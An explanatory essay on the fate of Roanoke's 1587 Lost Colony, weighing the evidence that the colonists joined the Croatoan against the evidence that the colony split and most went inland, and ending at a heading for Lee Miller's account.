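# The Roanoke lost colony and its possible absorption into Croatoan society

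## The 1587 colony, the failed relief voyages and the empty settlement

The Lost Colony was an English settlement on Roanoke Island, in what is now North Carolina. In August 1587 about 115 men, women and children stayed on the island while their governor, John White, sailed home for supplies. No supply ship reached them. When White came back in August 1590, the settlement was empty, and someone had carved CROATOAN on a post at its entrance. Croatoan was the name of an island to the south, now part of Hatteras Island, and of the Algonquian-speaking people who lived there.

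Historians hold three main views of what happened to the colonists: that they joined the Croatoan, that they split up and most went inland, or that they died or were killed. All three views rely on the same few facts, and most of those for 1587 and 1590 come from White, who wrote a narrative of each voyage. White was a painter as well as a governor and described places closely. He also had a daughter and a granddaughter in the colony and a reputation to protect, which matters most where he assigns blame.

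### The coast and its peoples

The Outer Banks, a chain of narrow, sandy islands, run along this coast, separated from the mainland by wide, shallow sounds. Arthur Barlowe, who captained one of the English ships that scouted the area in 1584, estimated that the islands stretched two hundred miles with only two or three openings to the sea. His report is in East Carolina University's *Hakluyt Text*, a transcription of accounts that the geographer Richard Hakluyt collected and printed. Roanoke Island lies behind the chain, close to the mainland. Albemarle Sound runs west from it for about fifty miles, to the mouths of the Chowan and Roanoke rivers. Croatoan was part of the chain, about fifty miles south of the settlement. People leaving Roanoke would have gone south by boat to reach Croatoan, or west to reach the interior.

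Ocean-going ships could not enter the sounds, so they anchored in open water off an inlet the English called Hatorask and sent boats in over a sandbar. The anchorage was bad, and storms drove English ships off it in June 1586, August 1587 and August 1590, each time changing what happened to the people on shore.

The Carolina Algonquians of this coast included the Croatoan, the Secotan, the Weapemeoc and the Chowanoke. They lived in small towns under chiefs called weroances. Thomas Harriot, a mathematician who spent a year among them, wrote that the strongest chief he dealt with had eighteen towns and could raise seven or eight hundred fighting men at most. The first chief who mattered to the English was Wingina, whose people held Roanoke Island and Dasamongueponke, a town on the mainland opposite.

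Sir Walter Raleigh, a favourite of Queen Elizabeth I, held her licence to settle this part of America, but he stayed in England and sent others. The 1584 expedition had two ships and about seventy-five soldiers and sailors, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *The Roanoke Colonies*. Wingina was recovering from battle wounds, so his brother Granganimeo received the visitors, traded deerskins for a tin dish and a copper kettle, and sent them food every day. The ships took two local men, Manteo and Wanchese, back to England. Manteo's mother and many of his relatives lived on Croatoan, while Wanchese came from Wingina's side of the sound. Both learned English, helped Harriot study their language, and returned in 1585. Manteo then worked with the English as a guide and interpreter for as long as he appears in English sources, but within a year the English counted Wanchese among their chief enemies.

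### The military colony of 1585–86

Raleigh's first colony was a garrison of about 107 men under Ralph Lane, a soldier. Sir Richard Grenville brought it over with seven vessels in the summer of 1585 and left it on Roanoke. Relations with the neighbours had already deteriorated. In July, Grenville's men had burned the town of Aquascogoc and its corn after someone there failed to return a stolen silver cup.

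Lane's company could not feed itself. In his account, which East Carolina University has transcribed, Lane admitted that his men had no fish traps, did not know how to make them, and had no seed corn. They lived on what Wingina's people gave or sold them. In March 1586 Lane went up Albemarle Sound to Chowanoke, held its chief Menatonon prisoner for two days, and kept the chief's son Skiko as a hostage. He then continued up the Roanoke River in search of copper. The people along the river left their towns before he arrived and took their corn with them, so his men ate a broth of dog meat and sassafras leaves on the way back.

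That spring Wingina, who had taken the new name Pemisapan, stopped selling food to the English. Lane believed that Wingina was also gathering allies for an attack in July and wanted hunger to scatter the English first. Lane heard this from his prisoner Skiko and later from one of Wingina's own men, but nobody recorded Wingina's account. Whether or not Wingina planned an attack, the English were hungry, and Lane did split up his company. He sent Captain Stafford and twenty men to Croatoan to feed themselves and watch for ships, posted another party at Hatorask, and sent sixteen or twenty men a week to the mainland to live on roots and oysters. A group of Englishmen had thus lived on Croatoan through a hungry season a year before the 1587 colonists arrived.

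On 1 June 1586 Lane crossed to the mainland on the pretext of making a complaint. Once among Wingina and his chief men, he gave a password and his soldiers opened fire. Wingina fell, got up and ran into the woods, where one of Lane's men followed him and came out with his head. Lane wrote that during the shooting he had looked out for Manteo's friends, to save them. He therefore knew that people friendly to the English could be present in a hostile town, which White learned a year later when he attacked some by mistake.

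A week after the killing, Sir Francis Drake's fleet arrived on its way home from raiding Spanish ports. Drake offered Lane a ship and four months' food. A four-day storm carried off the ship with the provisions and some of Lane's officers aboard, and the rest of the company went home with Drake. Raleigh's supply ship arrived almost immediately afterwards, found nobody and turned back. Grenville arrived with three more ships about two weeks later. He was unwilling to abandon the claim, so he left fifteen men on Roanoke with provisions for two years. An unsigned account that Hakluyt printed in 1589 described the storm as God's punishment for the "outrages" of Lane's men against the inhabitants, so some English readers had a critical version of events early on.

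### The colonists of 1587

Raleigh planned the second colony differently, giving White and twelve assistants a charter as the "Governour and Assistants of the Citie of Ralegh in Virginia", and they recruited families. White's narrative, reproduced in Virtual Jamestown's *The fourth Voyage made to Virginia with three ships*, gives the planned strength as 150 men, but fewer went. The National Park Service's *1587* counts 118 men, women and children on the voyage, and other counts run from about 112 to 121. Some of the variation may come from the date each historian chooses, because two Irishmen stayed behind in Puerto Rico, one colonist died within a week of landing, White left, and at least one baby was born.

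The colonists were settlers without a garrison of soldiers, but they had weapons. At Puerto Rico, White could assign thirty men with firearms, ten with pikes and ten with shields to a single landing party, though he may have been counting sailors. The colonists lacked supplies. White had hoped to get salt, cattle and young fruit trees in the Caribbean but got none. He blamed Simon Fernandes, the flagship's Portuguese-born pilot, and accused him of lying about where to find salt, faking a danger of shipwreck to prevent a landing, and deliberately abandoning one of the three ships off Portugal.

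The colony was supposed to settle on Chesapeake Bay, more than a hundred miles north by Lane's reckoning. The ships reached Hatorask on 22 July 1587, and White set out for Roanoke with forty men in the pinnace, a small sailing vessel. He meant only to speak to the fifteen men Grenville had left there and then sail on. As the pinnace pulled away, a gentleman acting for Fernandes called out to the sailors to leave the colonists on the island and bring back only White and two or three others. He said the summer was too far gone to land them anywhere else. White wrote that all the sailors sided with the pilot and that arguing was useless. White's account of the quarrel is the only one. The lateness of the season cannot be the whole explanation, since the ships stayed on the coast for another five weeks. White also did not explain why a governor with written orders from Raleigh gave way so quickly.

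On Roanoke the colonists found the bones of one of the fifteen men and no trace of the others. Someone had pulled down Lane's fort. The houses still stood, but melons had grown through the lower rooms, and deer were inside eating them. The colonists began repairs.

On 28 July George Howe, one of the twelve assistants, went off alone to catch crabs, two miles from the others. Men hidden in the reeds shot him sixteen times with arrows and then beat in his head. Two days later Stafford took twenty men and Manteo to Croatoan to find out how the English stood with their neighbours. The Croatoan prepared to fight, then ran when they saw the guns, and came back only when Manteo called to them in their own language. They asked the English not to take any of their corn, because they had little, and then feasted them. They also asked for a badge that would mark them as friends when they met the English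 away from home. Lane's soldiers had mistaken several of them for Wingina's men the year before, and one man still lay lame from his wound. White did not record that the English gave them a badge.

The Croatoan also said that thirty men from Secotan, Aquascogoc and Dasamongueponke had attacked Grenville's party on Roanoke, killed two of them and set fire to their storehouse. The survivors had escaped in a boat, and nobody knew where they had gone. The Croatoan attributed Howe's killing to the remnant of Wingina's men, who were now living at Dasamongueponke with Wanchese. Two of the three towns involved in the attack on Grenville's party had a clear grievance against the English, who had burned Aquascogoc in 1585 and killed Wingina in 1586.

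White offered the mainland towns a general pardon on both sides, and the Croatoan leaders promised to bring him the chiefs, or their answer, within seven days. No answer came. On the night of 8 August White crossed to Dasamongueponke with Stafford and twenty-four men, including Manteo as guide, and before dawn they attacked a group sitting round a fire. The English shot one person through the body and chased the rest into the reeds. Then a man ran up to Stafford, calling him by name. The group was Croatoan and had come over to harvest the crops that Howe's killers had left behind when they fled. One woman, a chief's wife, escaped death only because the English noticed the child on her back. White's men gathered the ripe corn, peas, pumpkins and tobacco and took the Croatoan party back to Roanoke with them. White wrote that Manteo was upset but told his people it was their own fault for not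 bringing the chiefs on the promised day.

Ten days after the Croatoan asked for a way to be recognised, the English attacked them by mistake. The Croatoan were the colony's only friends, and White mentioned no break with them afterwards. On 13 August, on Raleigh's orders, the English baptised Manteo and named him lord of Roanoke and Dasamongueponke. On 18 August White's daughter Elenor, the wife of Ananias Dare, gave birth to a girl, whom they christened Virginia.

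The colonists now needed someone to go back to England and press for supplies. Only one of the assistants was willing, and the others thought him unfit. A second man agreed but changed his mind the next day. On 22 August the whole company asked White to go. He refused at first, saying that enemies in England would accuse him of luring people to a country where he never meant to live. He also worried that his belongings might go missing, since the colonists intended soon to move fifty miles inland ("further up into the maine"). They gave him a sealed bond for his goods and a signed statement that he was leaving against his will. White copied the full statement into his narrative, evidently with those enemies in mind. He sailed on 27 August 1587.

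### Three years without relief

The passage home took ten weeks. An accident at the capstan injured most of the fifteen men on White's ship as they raised anchor. Fernandes, in the larger ship, stayed near the Azores to hunt for enemy ships and seize cargoes to sell. White's ship nearly ran out of water and ended up in the west of Ireland. He landed in Cornwall on 5 November.

Raleigh met White on 20 November and at once ordered a pinnace to take out what the colonists needed, with a larger fleet under Grenville to follow. But Spain was preparing the Armada, its fleet for invading England, and Elizabeth ordered English ships to stay close to home (National Park Service, *1590 Voyage*). White was ready to leave within four months of his return, but the Privy Council, the Queen's chief ministers, forbade him to go (National Park Service, *Search for the Lost Colony*). In March 1588 Grenville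 had a fleet preparing for Virginia, but the government ordered him to hand it over to the navy, and war duties kept both him and Raleigh busy that year (park handbook, NPS History).

The Council did release two vessels that were too small to be of use against Spain, the thirty-ton *Brave* and the twenty-five-ton *Roe*. White left the Devon port of Bideford with them on 28 April 1588. The crews wasted the colony's best chance of early help by chasing and fighting other ships for plunder, until French ships attacked them and took the supplies. Bideford Town Council's *The Spanish Intervention* reports that they turned back at Madeira, before crossing the Atlantic. The National Park Service acknowledges that the ships were poorly equipped and the sea full of enemies, but also counts the pursuit of Spanish treasure ships among the likely causes of the failure. An unarmed, direct crossing might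 also have failed, but nobody attempted one.

England defeated the Armada that summer, but White did not sail again until 20 March 1590, some nineteen months later. Many accounts attribute the delay to a ban on shipping that lasted through 1589. The National Park Service notes that fighting with Spain in the Atlantic continued for several years after the Armada, so restrictions may well have played a part. Money was probably a problem too. The American venture had already cost £30,000, a very large sum in the 1580s, and the National Park Service notes that investors were withdrawing and Raleigh's enthusiasm was fading even before the 1587 colonists sailed.

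In the end White travelled as a passenger with the London merchant John Wattes's privateers, private warships licensed to rob the enemy. Virtual Jamestown's *The fift voyage of M. John White into the West Indies* is his day-by-day account, mostly of robbery. The ships burned a Spanish hamlet on the island of Mona, waited for weeks off Hispaniola for the Santo Domingo fleet, chased fourteen of its ships when it appeared, captured one, and looked for more prizes off Cuba.

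This delayed White by about ten weeks compared with the 1587 voyage. In 1587 the colonists passed Dominica, the usual first landfall in the Caribbean, on 19 June and reached Hatorask 33 days later. In 1590 the privateers sighted Dominica on 30 April and took 107 days. At the 1587 pace, White would have reached Hatorask in the first days of June. He arrived on 15 August, after a week of storms along the coast. June could also be stormy, as Lane had found in 1586, but arriving then would have left most of the summer for a search.

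The Armada explains only part of White's delay, though short histories often present it as the whole cause. It explains the loss of Grenville's fleet in the spring of 1588, the most serious single setback, and the weakness of the ships that did sail. It does not explain what their crews did at sea or the ten extra weeks in the Caribbean in 1590, and it only indirectly explains the nineteen months in between.

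### What White found in August 1590

On the evening of 12 August the ships anchored off the northeast end of Croatoan, and in the morning crews in the ships' boats measured the depth of the water over a shoal there. White recorded no landing and no attempt to signal. He had no reason yet to think that the colonists were on that island. The ships went on to Hatorask, where he saw smoke rising from Roanoke, which gave him hope. The next day the search party saw a second column of smoke to the southwest and walked a long way across the sand to reach it, but found no one there.

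On 17 August they tried to reach Roanoke while a northeast wind drove heavy surf over the bar. The first boat got through half full of water. The second overturned, and seven of its eleven men drowned, including Captain Edward Spicer, who had brought over the last of the colonists in 1587. The sailors then wanted to give up the search, and White wrote that he and Captain Cooke, the commander, had to persuade them to continue. Nineteen men went on in two boats. They overshot the settlement in the dark, saw a large fire in the woods and anchored near it. They blew a trumpet and sang English songs, but nobody answered. At daybreak they found only burning grass and dead trees.

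On 18 August 1590, Virginia Dare's third birthday, White and his men walked round the north end of the island and saw fresh footprints in the sand, which White took to be those of local people. His account of the next few hours, in *John White Returns to Roanoke*, is the fullest description of the site. At the top of a sandy bank they found the letters CRO cut into a tree, with no cross above them. White recognised the letters as a signal. Before he left in 1587, he and the colonists had agreed that if they moved they would carve the name of the place they had gone to, and add a cross above it if they were in distress.

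The houses at the settlement were gone. White wrote that they had been "taken downe" and mentioned no burning. A high palisade of tree trunks, with projecting defences like a fort's, stood in their place. The colonists had been living in scattered houses when he left, so they had put a great deal of labour into defence after he sailed. Someone had stripped the bark from one of the main posts, to the right of the entrance, and carved CROATOAN in clear capitals five feet above the ground, again without a cross. Those who think the colonists joined the Croatoan and those who do not disagree mainly about how strong the carving is as evidence.

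Iron bars, two pigs of lead, four iron guns and some shot lay inside the palisade, nearly covered by grass and weeds. The colonists' boats were gone from the creek, and so were the small cannon that White had left with them. In an old trench, the sailors found five chests that the colonists had buried and other people had since dug up. Three were White's. His books had lost their covers, rain had rotted his maps and pictures, and rust had eaten through his armour. The weeds and rust indicate that the colonists left well before August 1590, but the exact year can't be determined from them.

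White was sure that the men of Dasamongueponke had watched the colonists leave for Croatoan and then dug wherever they suspected buried goods. This was a reasonable guess, but he had seen nobody. He grieved over his belongings and, in the same sentence, rejoiced at what he called a "certaine token" that the colonists were safe on Manteo's island. He mentioned no bodies, graves or signs of a fight, but he had only part of a day to look before the sky darkened and the party hurried back to the boats.

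The poor anchorage and the state of the gear kept the ships from going to Croatoan. The next morning White, Cooke and the others agreed to sail there, and the wind was favourable, but the cable broke as the crew hauled up the anchor. The flagship drifted towards the shore, dropped another anchor and still nearly ran aground. It got clear only because the crew let that cable go too and the ship chanced on a deeper channel. That left it with one of its original four anchors. Food was short, and the casks of fresh water were still on the beach because the sea had been too rough to load them the night before.

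With the weather getting worse, Cooke's company decided to winter in the Caribbean and visit the colonists in the spring. White said he had begged for this plan. The crew hoped it would make "2 rich voyages of one". The second ship, the *Moonlight*, was leaking and went straight home. On 28 August a storm from the west blew the flagship off its course for Trinidad and towards the Azores, where it met an English fleet waiting for Spanish treasure. White landed at Plymouth on 24 October 1590 and never went back to America. By 1593 he was living in County Cork, Ireland, according to American Journeys, and he may have died in 1606.

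## The view that the colonists joined the Croatoan

Scott Dawson and Mark Horton are the best-known supporters of the view that the colonists joined the Croatoan. Dawson grew up in Buxton, on Hatteras Island, and founded the Croatoan Archaeological Society. Horton, a British archaeologist, began digging on the island in 2009 and leads the society's excavations. In *Have We Found the “Lost Colony”?*, Dawson (2025) wrote that the colony was "never lost, but, rather, abandoned at Croatoan". Kathleen DuVal, a historian at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, agrees with them about the colonists' destination. "They wrote exactly where they were going: to Croatoan," she said in Live Science's *'Lost Colony' of Roanoke may have assimilated into Indigenous society, archaeologist claims*.

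### The case for Croatoan

The argument starts from the code that White and the colonists agreed on in 1587. If the colonists moved, they would leave the name of the place they had gone to, adding a cross if they were in distress. The message White found was therefore one he had asked for. Dawson compares him to a man who asks his wife to leave a note naming the restaurant where they will have dinner, comes home to a note naming the Shipwreck Grill, and goes there. The journalist Andrew Lawler (2018), in *The ‘Lost’ Colony of Roanoke*, found the analogy hard to dispute.

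The letters CRO on the tree might have been an unfinished word, but the full name on the entrance post left no doubt which place the colonists meant. Somebody had also taken the time to strip the bark and cut eight neat capitals. Spivack (2025) reports in *Did the Lost Colony of Roanoke Disappear or Just Assimilate?* that DuVal takes the missing cross as a sign that they did not leave in a hurry. The dismantled houses also suggest an orderly departure. Dawson thinks the colonists could have knocked out the frames' wooden pins, carried the timbers south by boat and rebuilt the houses on Croatoan. They could equally have taken the timbers inland.

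Croatoan was also the obvious place to look for help. Manteo came from there, and Lawler considers his people the most important English allies, and quite probably the only ones. Lawler adds that this would hold even if White had misread or invented the carving. The men who killed George Howe lived on the mainland, and Dawson, speaking to Coastal Review, asked why the colonists would have gone there to be murdered. DuVal argues that the colonists could not have fed themselves on Roanoke, so they needed a Native town to feed them or take them in, and the Croatoan were the most likely hosts. Whether the Croatoan had enough food for them is disputed.

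The Croatoan had reasons to accept the colonists. Lawler thinks that the Croatoan may not have greatly outnumbered them and that they faced stronger enemies on the mainland. English weapons and tools would have helped the Croatoan, who expected White to return with more. Manteo could speak with both groups. Lawler suggests that he was the natural person to lead the colony after White left, since none of the assistants is known to have visited the region before or to have spoken the local language.

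Dawson makes the alliance sound firmer than White's narrative does. In Public Radio East's *Weird Science* (2026), he said that the Croatoan crossed to the mainland, crushed the other tribes and gave their corn to the English. White described no such battle, only the night raid in which the English attacked Croatoan harvesters by mistake. Michael Oberg, a historian at the State University of New York at Geneseo, wrote in *The Coward John White* that this attack left the colony "with no friends, and little provision". That also seems too strong, because White was still calling the Croatoan "our friends" in 1590, although he had sailed only eighteen days after the attack and could not know how they felt by the winter. According to History News Network's *Roanoke’s ‘Lost Colony’ Was Never Lost, New Book Says*, Malinda Maynor Lowery, a historian from the Lumbee, a Native people of North Carolina,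 thinks that the settlers probably took refuge with the Croatoan despite the violence.

The last part of the case is that White himself concluded the colonists were on Croatoan. He knew about the plan to move fifty miles inland, and mentioned it in the same sentence in which he explained the code, but he still tried to sail to Croatoan the next morning. He obviously wanted his daughter to be alive, and Lawler considers whether he made up the carving to hide his failings or protect Raleigh. But Captain Cooke and a party of sailors were with him on Roanoke, and any of them could have contradicted the story.

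### Some of them, all of them, and becoming Croatoan

People who say the colonists "joined the Croatoan" may mean that some of them went to the island, that all of them did, or that those who went became Croatoan. These claims need different evidence, and the carving supports some better than others.

It is good evidence that at least some colonists went, or meant to go. Coastal Review reports that nearly every historian believes this. Nick Luccketti, an archaeologist with the First Colony Foundation, which has excavated the inland Site X, also accepts that some colonists probably went to Croatoan. Oberg is more doubtful, writing in *I'm So Bored with the Lost Colonists* that most historians who consider the idea are unpersuaded. Even so, he allows that a small party may have gone there to watch for White's return, since English ships would probably have passed that way.

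The evidence that everyone went is much weaker. Dawson told Coastal Review that "they didn't split up", but Horton has taken different positions. At a talk in Hatteras village he said that all hundred or so colonists had gone to Croatoan, and called this "the most economical solution to the problem". In June 2018, however, he said "I would never argue that they all end up here" (quoted in Lawler 2018, *It Was America's First English Colony. Then It Was Gone*). He suspected then that the colonists had sent the women and children to the island. More recently he told Live Science that it was still a mystery whether some colonists had moved elsewhere.

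The carving White found does not show how many colonists went to Croatoan. The best argument that all of them did is that he found only one name. He had told the colonists to carve the name of the place where they settled, and a divided colony could have carved two. But White already expected them to go inland, so a group that went there may have seen less need to tell him than a group that changed the plan and went to Croatoan. If only a few people had gone to the island to meet the relief ships, CROATOAN would also have been the most useful word to leave, because White could have asked them where the others were.

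The carving is not evidence that the colonists became Croatoan. They could have camped near a Croatoan town, as Stafford's twenty men did in 1586, and gone on living as an English settlement waiting for ships. The case for absorption depends on what would have happened as the wait grew longer. According to Lawler, deerskin would probably have replaced worn-out wool, bows and nets would have replaced guns once the powder ran out, and people who needed Carolina Algonquian every day would have spoken less and less English. Dawson adds that the colony had 86 single men and only eight single women, so many of the men would have had to marry outside it. All this is plausible, but it assumes that the colonists survived the first years and stayed.

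Some scholars accept one of these claims and doubt another. Oberg is not convinced that Croatoan was the main destination, but Lawler quotes him as concluding that the colonists "became Algonquians and were no longer English men and women". Karen Kupperman, a historian at New York University whom Lawler also quotes, thinks some of them were probably absorbed into the Native population but does not say which people took them in. By contrast, Whitney Leeson, who teaches history and anthropology at Roanoke College, told Spivack that it was "a bit of a stretch" to infer absorption from traces of ironworking on Hatteras. Horton and Dawson now rely heavily on those traces and on other European objects from Cape Creek, though trade could also explain some of these finds.

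### What White could not learn from the carving

The colonists carved no date. They could have left at almost any time after building the palisade, though by August 1590 they had been gone long enough for weeds to grow inside it. The carving also does not show whether the move succeeded, since whoever cut the letters presumably did so before leaving. White therefore went beyond his evidence when he wrote of their "safe being at Croatoan". He knew where they had meant to go, but not whether the boats had arrived or whether the Croatoan had been able to support them through a winter.

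The missing cross is also hard to interpret. Dawson thinks attacks by the Secotan probably drove the colonists off Roanoke, and Lawler regards the palisade as a clear sign that they expected an attack. Colonists facing that threat might have been expected to carve a cross. One possible explanation is that they left in good order before the danger became acute, and reserved the cross for an emergency. If so, its absence suggests that they did not panic on the day they left, but not that they had been safe until then.

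The strongest objection is that White mentioned no fire, boat or person at Croatoan when his ships anchored off its northeast end on the evening of 12 August 1590 and stayed the night. They were probably not far from modern Buxton, where a Croatoan town stood. If a hundred English people were living there and hoping for relief, they had a chance to see the ships. Englishmen posted on Croatoan had spotted Drake's fleet in 1586, as Dawson himself points out. In his narrative, reproduced by Virtual Jamestown, White also describes how two nearly starved Spaniards on the coast of Hispaniola lit a fire as the English passed earlier on the 1590 voyage, and the ships took them aboard.

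There are several possible replies. Nobody on the ships was looking for colonists at Croatoan, because White had not yet seen the carving. A few days later, off Hatorask, he had the gunner fire three cannon at intervals so that the colonists would hear them, but he recorded no such signal at Croatoan. The ships may also have been far from shore. They had anchored because of a shoal that ran two or three leagues (roughly six to nine miles) into the sea, and the crews took their last depth measurement two leagues from land. The site Horton has excavated is beside the sound, across the island from the anchorage. Anyone who did see the sails could not have been sure they were English, and England was at war with Spain.

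The colonists may have been elsewhere that week. A group of Croatoan had been harvesting on the mainland in August 1587, and Lawler thinks colonists living with them may well have moved back and forth across the sound with the seasons.

These replies work better for some versions of the view than for others. A large English group keeping a regular lookout over the ocean is unlikely to have missed two ships at anchor, or to have seen them and done nothing. A few dozen people living among the Croatoan, no longer expecting rescue after three years, are much more likely to have missed them. White would also have met silence if the colonists had reached the island in 1588 and then died or moved on.

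### How the colony came to be called lost

White did not think the colonists had vanished, and Lawler argues that for a long time few other people did either. "It was only in the 19th century that the Lost Colony was 'lost,'" he said in Salon's *Why white nationalists love the mystery of Roanoke, the lost colony* (2018). Before that, most people had forgotten the venture, and some who remembered it took for granted that the colonists had been absorbed into Native society. The explorer John Lawson, who visited the area in 1701, assumed they had adopted the customs of their Native relations.

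According to Lawler in *Roanoke Island*, the change began in 1834, when the historian George Bancroft published a best-selling history that treated the colony's end as a romantic mystery and drew attention to Virginia Dare as the first child of English parents born in the country. Three years later, Eliza Lanesford Cushing coined the name "Lost Colony" in a magazine story in which a grown-up Virginia dazzles the Indians but remains chaste. Other writers took up the theme, and in a popular 1901 poem a Native shaman turns Virginia into a white doe.

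Lawler thinks people continued to regard the colony as lost because of their ideas about race. Marriage between white and non-white people was long illegal in North Carolina and throughout the South, so a story in which the first English families married into a Native people was unwelcome. At the Jamestown exposition of 1907, North Carolina's exhibit celebrated Virginia Dare as a child of "pure Caucasian blood". In 1910 the state's Episcopal bishop told a crowd on Roanoke Island to forget the idea that the colonists had mixed with Native Americans. He preferred to think they had died, which he called "a nobler fate".

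However, Lawler himself told Lucchesi (2021), in *The Lingering Mystery Behind the Lost Roanoke Colony*, that the competing idea of a massacre took hold much earlier. In 1622 the Powhatan, the Algonquian people around Jamestown, attacked the English there and killed about a third of them. The English then began to assume, two centuries before Bancroft, that the Roanoke colonists had died in the same way.

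Some writers after him also broke the taboo. In 1888 Hamilton McMillan, in *Sir Walter Raleigh's lost colony*, used the traditions of a North Carolina Indian tribe to explain the colonists' fate. Stephen Weeks published *The Lost Colony of Roanoke: Its Fate and Survival* in 1891. Both men put "lost colony" in their titles while arguing that colonists had survived, so the phrase did not always mean that they had died. The phrase was also in print long before 1937, when the outdoor play that Dawson blames for the whole mystery opened on Roanoke Island.

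Lawler explains persuasively why many Americans preferred a mystery or a martyrdom to the answer on the post, and his argument is a good reason not to treat the popularity of those stories as evidence. But it can't show where the colonists went after August 1587. The bishop had a bad reason for believing that they died, but they may still have died. Lawson wrote before the taboo took its nineteenth-century form, but more than a century after the colonists left Roanoke. Present-day readers have preferences too. Dawson calls the events on Hatteras "a story of brotherhood and friendship rather than violence and hatred", and his account leaves out the English attack on the Croatoan.

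## The view that the colony split and most went inland

In his 1590 narrative White mentioned two places where the colonists might have gone. One was Croatoan. He did not name the other, but wrote that when he left in 1587 the colonists "were prepared to remoue from Roanoak 50 miles into the maine", in the spelling of Hakluyt's *Principal Navigations, Voyages of the English*. The "maine" was the mainland, so he can't have meant Croatoan, which is about the right distance from Roanoke but lies on the Outer Banks. Either the colonists changed their minds after White sailed, or some of them carried out the plan and the carved word refers to only part of the colony. Supporters of dispersal take the second view, and most think a small party went to Croatoan to meet the relief ships while the main group settled inland.

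### The fifty-mile plan

White mentioned the plan to move fifty miles inland in his narratives of both voyages. In the first, he brought it up only because he was worried about his belongings, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. Fifty miles matches the distance from Roanoke Island to the western end of Albemarle Sound, where the Chowan and Roanoke rivers enter it. Lane's soldiers had explored that country in March 1586, so the English knew something about it. Chesapeake Bay was further away, and the country to the southwest belonged to towns that had attacked Grenville's men.

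White's wording also allows for more than one settlement. He told the colonists to add a cross if they were in distress "in any of those places", although he had just mentioned a single move inland. The plural may be loose writing, or he and the colonists may have discussed several sites.

The usual argument for a split is about food. The First Colony Foundation argues that no single tribe could have taken in a hundred or more newcomers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Pottery Fragments May Hold Clues to Roanoke Colonists’ Fate*. Luccketti, who leads its excavations, said of Croatoan in Lawler's (2020) *Newfound survivor camp may explain fate of the famed Lost Colony*, "You don't just dump a hundred people on an island in a drought." Horton also told Lawler that the finds on the island and the mainland support the idea of a split. He compared the colonists to shipwreck survivors, who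 often end up in several camps.

The Foundation cites Lane's company as a precedent because it scattered to find food in 1586 and got through the spring. But Lane's men were apart for only a few weeks, stayed under his command and regrouped when Drake's fleet arrived. Their example makes it likely that hungry colonists would have split up, but it is much weaker evidence that the colonists founded separate settlements and stayed in them.

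### The party waiting at Croatoan

A waiting party makes practical sense. Nobody on a ship off the Outer Banks could have seen a settlement fifty miles up Albemarle Sound, and the ships were too large to enter the sounds to look for it. A few colonists living among friends on Croatoan could have watched for ships and then guided White's boats inland. If so, the colonists carved the word on the post to show White where to ask for directions, and it does not conflict with the plan to move fifty miles inland.

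James Horn, a historian then at Colonial Williamsburg, adopted this idea in his 2010 book *A Kingdom Strange*, which Titus (2014) summarises. Horn took it from the British historian David Beers Quinn, who proposed that the main group went north to Chesapeake Bay. In Quinn's theory, the small party at first stayed on Roanoke, according to American Heritage's *Roanoke's Lost Colony Found*.

Some accounts give numbers for the split. Waggoner, in *Researchers from British Museum in London say they have new clue*, an Associated Press report, gives the split as about 95 colonists going inland and two dozen going to Croatoan. Neither White nor anyone else who saw the colony left such figures. Waggoner's two numbers also add up to slightly more than the 116 settlers in the same report.

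The hypothesis has two weaknesses. First, White did not record any agreement to leave a party on the coast, and he took CROATOAN to be the place where the colonists had settled, as the code implied. Second, nobody came to meet his ships off Croatoan in August 1590, which is harder to explain if the colonists had posted lookouts there. By that third summer the lookouts may have given up, joined the others inland or died, but supporters have to add one of these assumptions to the hypothesis.

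### Where the main group may have gone

Horn places the main settlement on high ground between the mouths of the Chowan and Roanoke rivers. In the Colonial Williamsburg interview *Hidden Symbols and Invisible Ink*, he said he had identified Salmon Creek, a small river nearby, in his book as the colonists' first stop after they left the island. His case rests on White's statement that the colonists planned to move fifty miles inland and on what Lane's men had learned about the area. He also gives weight to the Zúñiga map, a sketch from the early years of Jamestown.

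Roberta Estes, a genetic genealogist, doubts that the colonists would have chosen this spot. In Native Heritage Project's *John White Map Chowan Fort Discovery* (2012), she points out that it lay between two peoples Lane had antagonised: the Chowanoke, whose chief he had seized, and the Moratuc, who lived along the Roanoke River and had shot at his boats. Estes asks why 117 settlers would have gone there when they had friends on Hatteras. She also notes that explorers from the Jamestown region were active in the area by 1654 and reported no fort or ruins.

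Estes overstates the danger in one respect, because she dates the killing of Wingina to 1587, but Lane's soldiers killed him in 1586. Relations with the inland peoples were also more mixed than her account implies. Lane reported that Okisko, the chief of the Weapemeoc, pledged allegiance to Queen Elizabeth in the spring of 1586 and later refused to join Wingina's attack. Skiko, the Chowanoke hostage, gave the warning about that attack. Lane had an interest in making his diplomacy look successful, so the pledge may not have meant much. Even so, the colonists could reasonably have hoped for a better reception up the sound than at Dasamongueponke, though not as good as on Croatoan.

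The First Colony Foundation has moved away from the idea of one large inland settlement. It proposed in a 2020 release, quoted by Coastal Review, that many of the colonists had split into "numerous small settlement groups". Its best candidate for a host town is Mettaquem, a walled Weapemeoc town near Salmon Creek. Clay Swindell, an archaeologist who has studied the town for the Foundation, told Lawler that 80 to 100 people lived there. A hundred colonists would have doubled its population, so the Foundation's argument against a mass move to Croatoan also applies to Mettaquem.

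*Lost & Found!* (Roanoke-Chowan News-Herald, 2020) reports the new account that Phil Evans, the Foundation's president, gave to county officials. He thinks that refugees lived under the protection of Native warriors at Site X, just outside Mettaquem, and that others received land at Site Y, two miles away, where they could support themselves. Other families may have had similar plots elsewhere. Evans names the Chowanoke as the hosts, although Mettaquem was a Weapemeoc town. His version does not require a fort, so the archaeologists' failure to find one counts against it much less than against Horn's.

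However, the groups in this version are very small. Luccketti told WUNC's *What Is Site X And What Does It Tell Us* that Site X probably held six to ten colonists, and he suggested to Lawler that Site Y may have been home to a single family. Other archaeologists dispute that the English pottery from the two sites belonged to colonists, and even if it did, it would account for perhaps fifteen of about 115 people. A later article in Coastal Review refers only to "a small number" of colonists in Bertie County. The claim that most of the colony went inland therefore still depends on White's report of the plan and on further settlements that nobody has found.

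The Foundation's members also disagree about whether any colonists went to Croatoan. Evans told the officials that he saw no archaeological or historical evidence of a move to Hatteras, because the land there could not have supported the colonists. Luccketti accepts that some of them went there, and his position is easier to defend because the carving is historical evidence.

### Lee Miller's account

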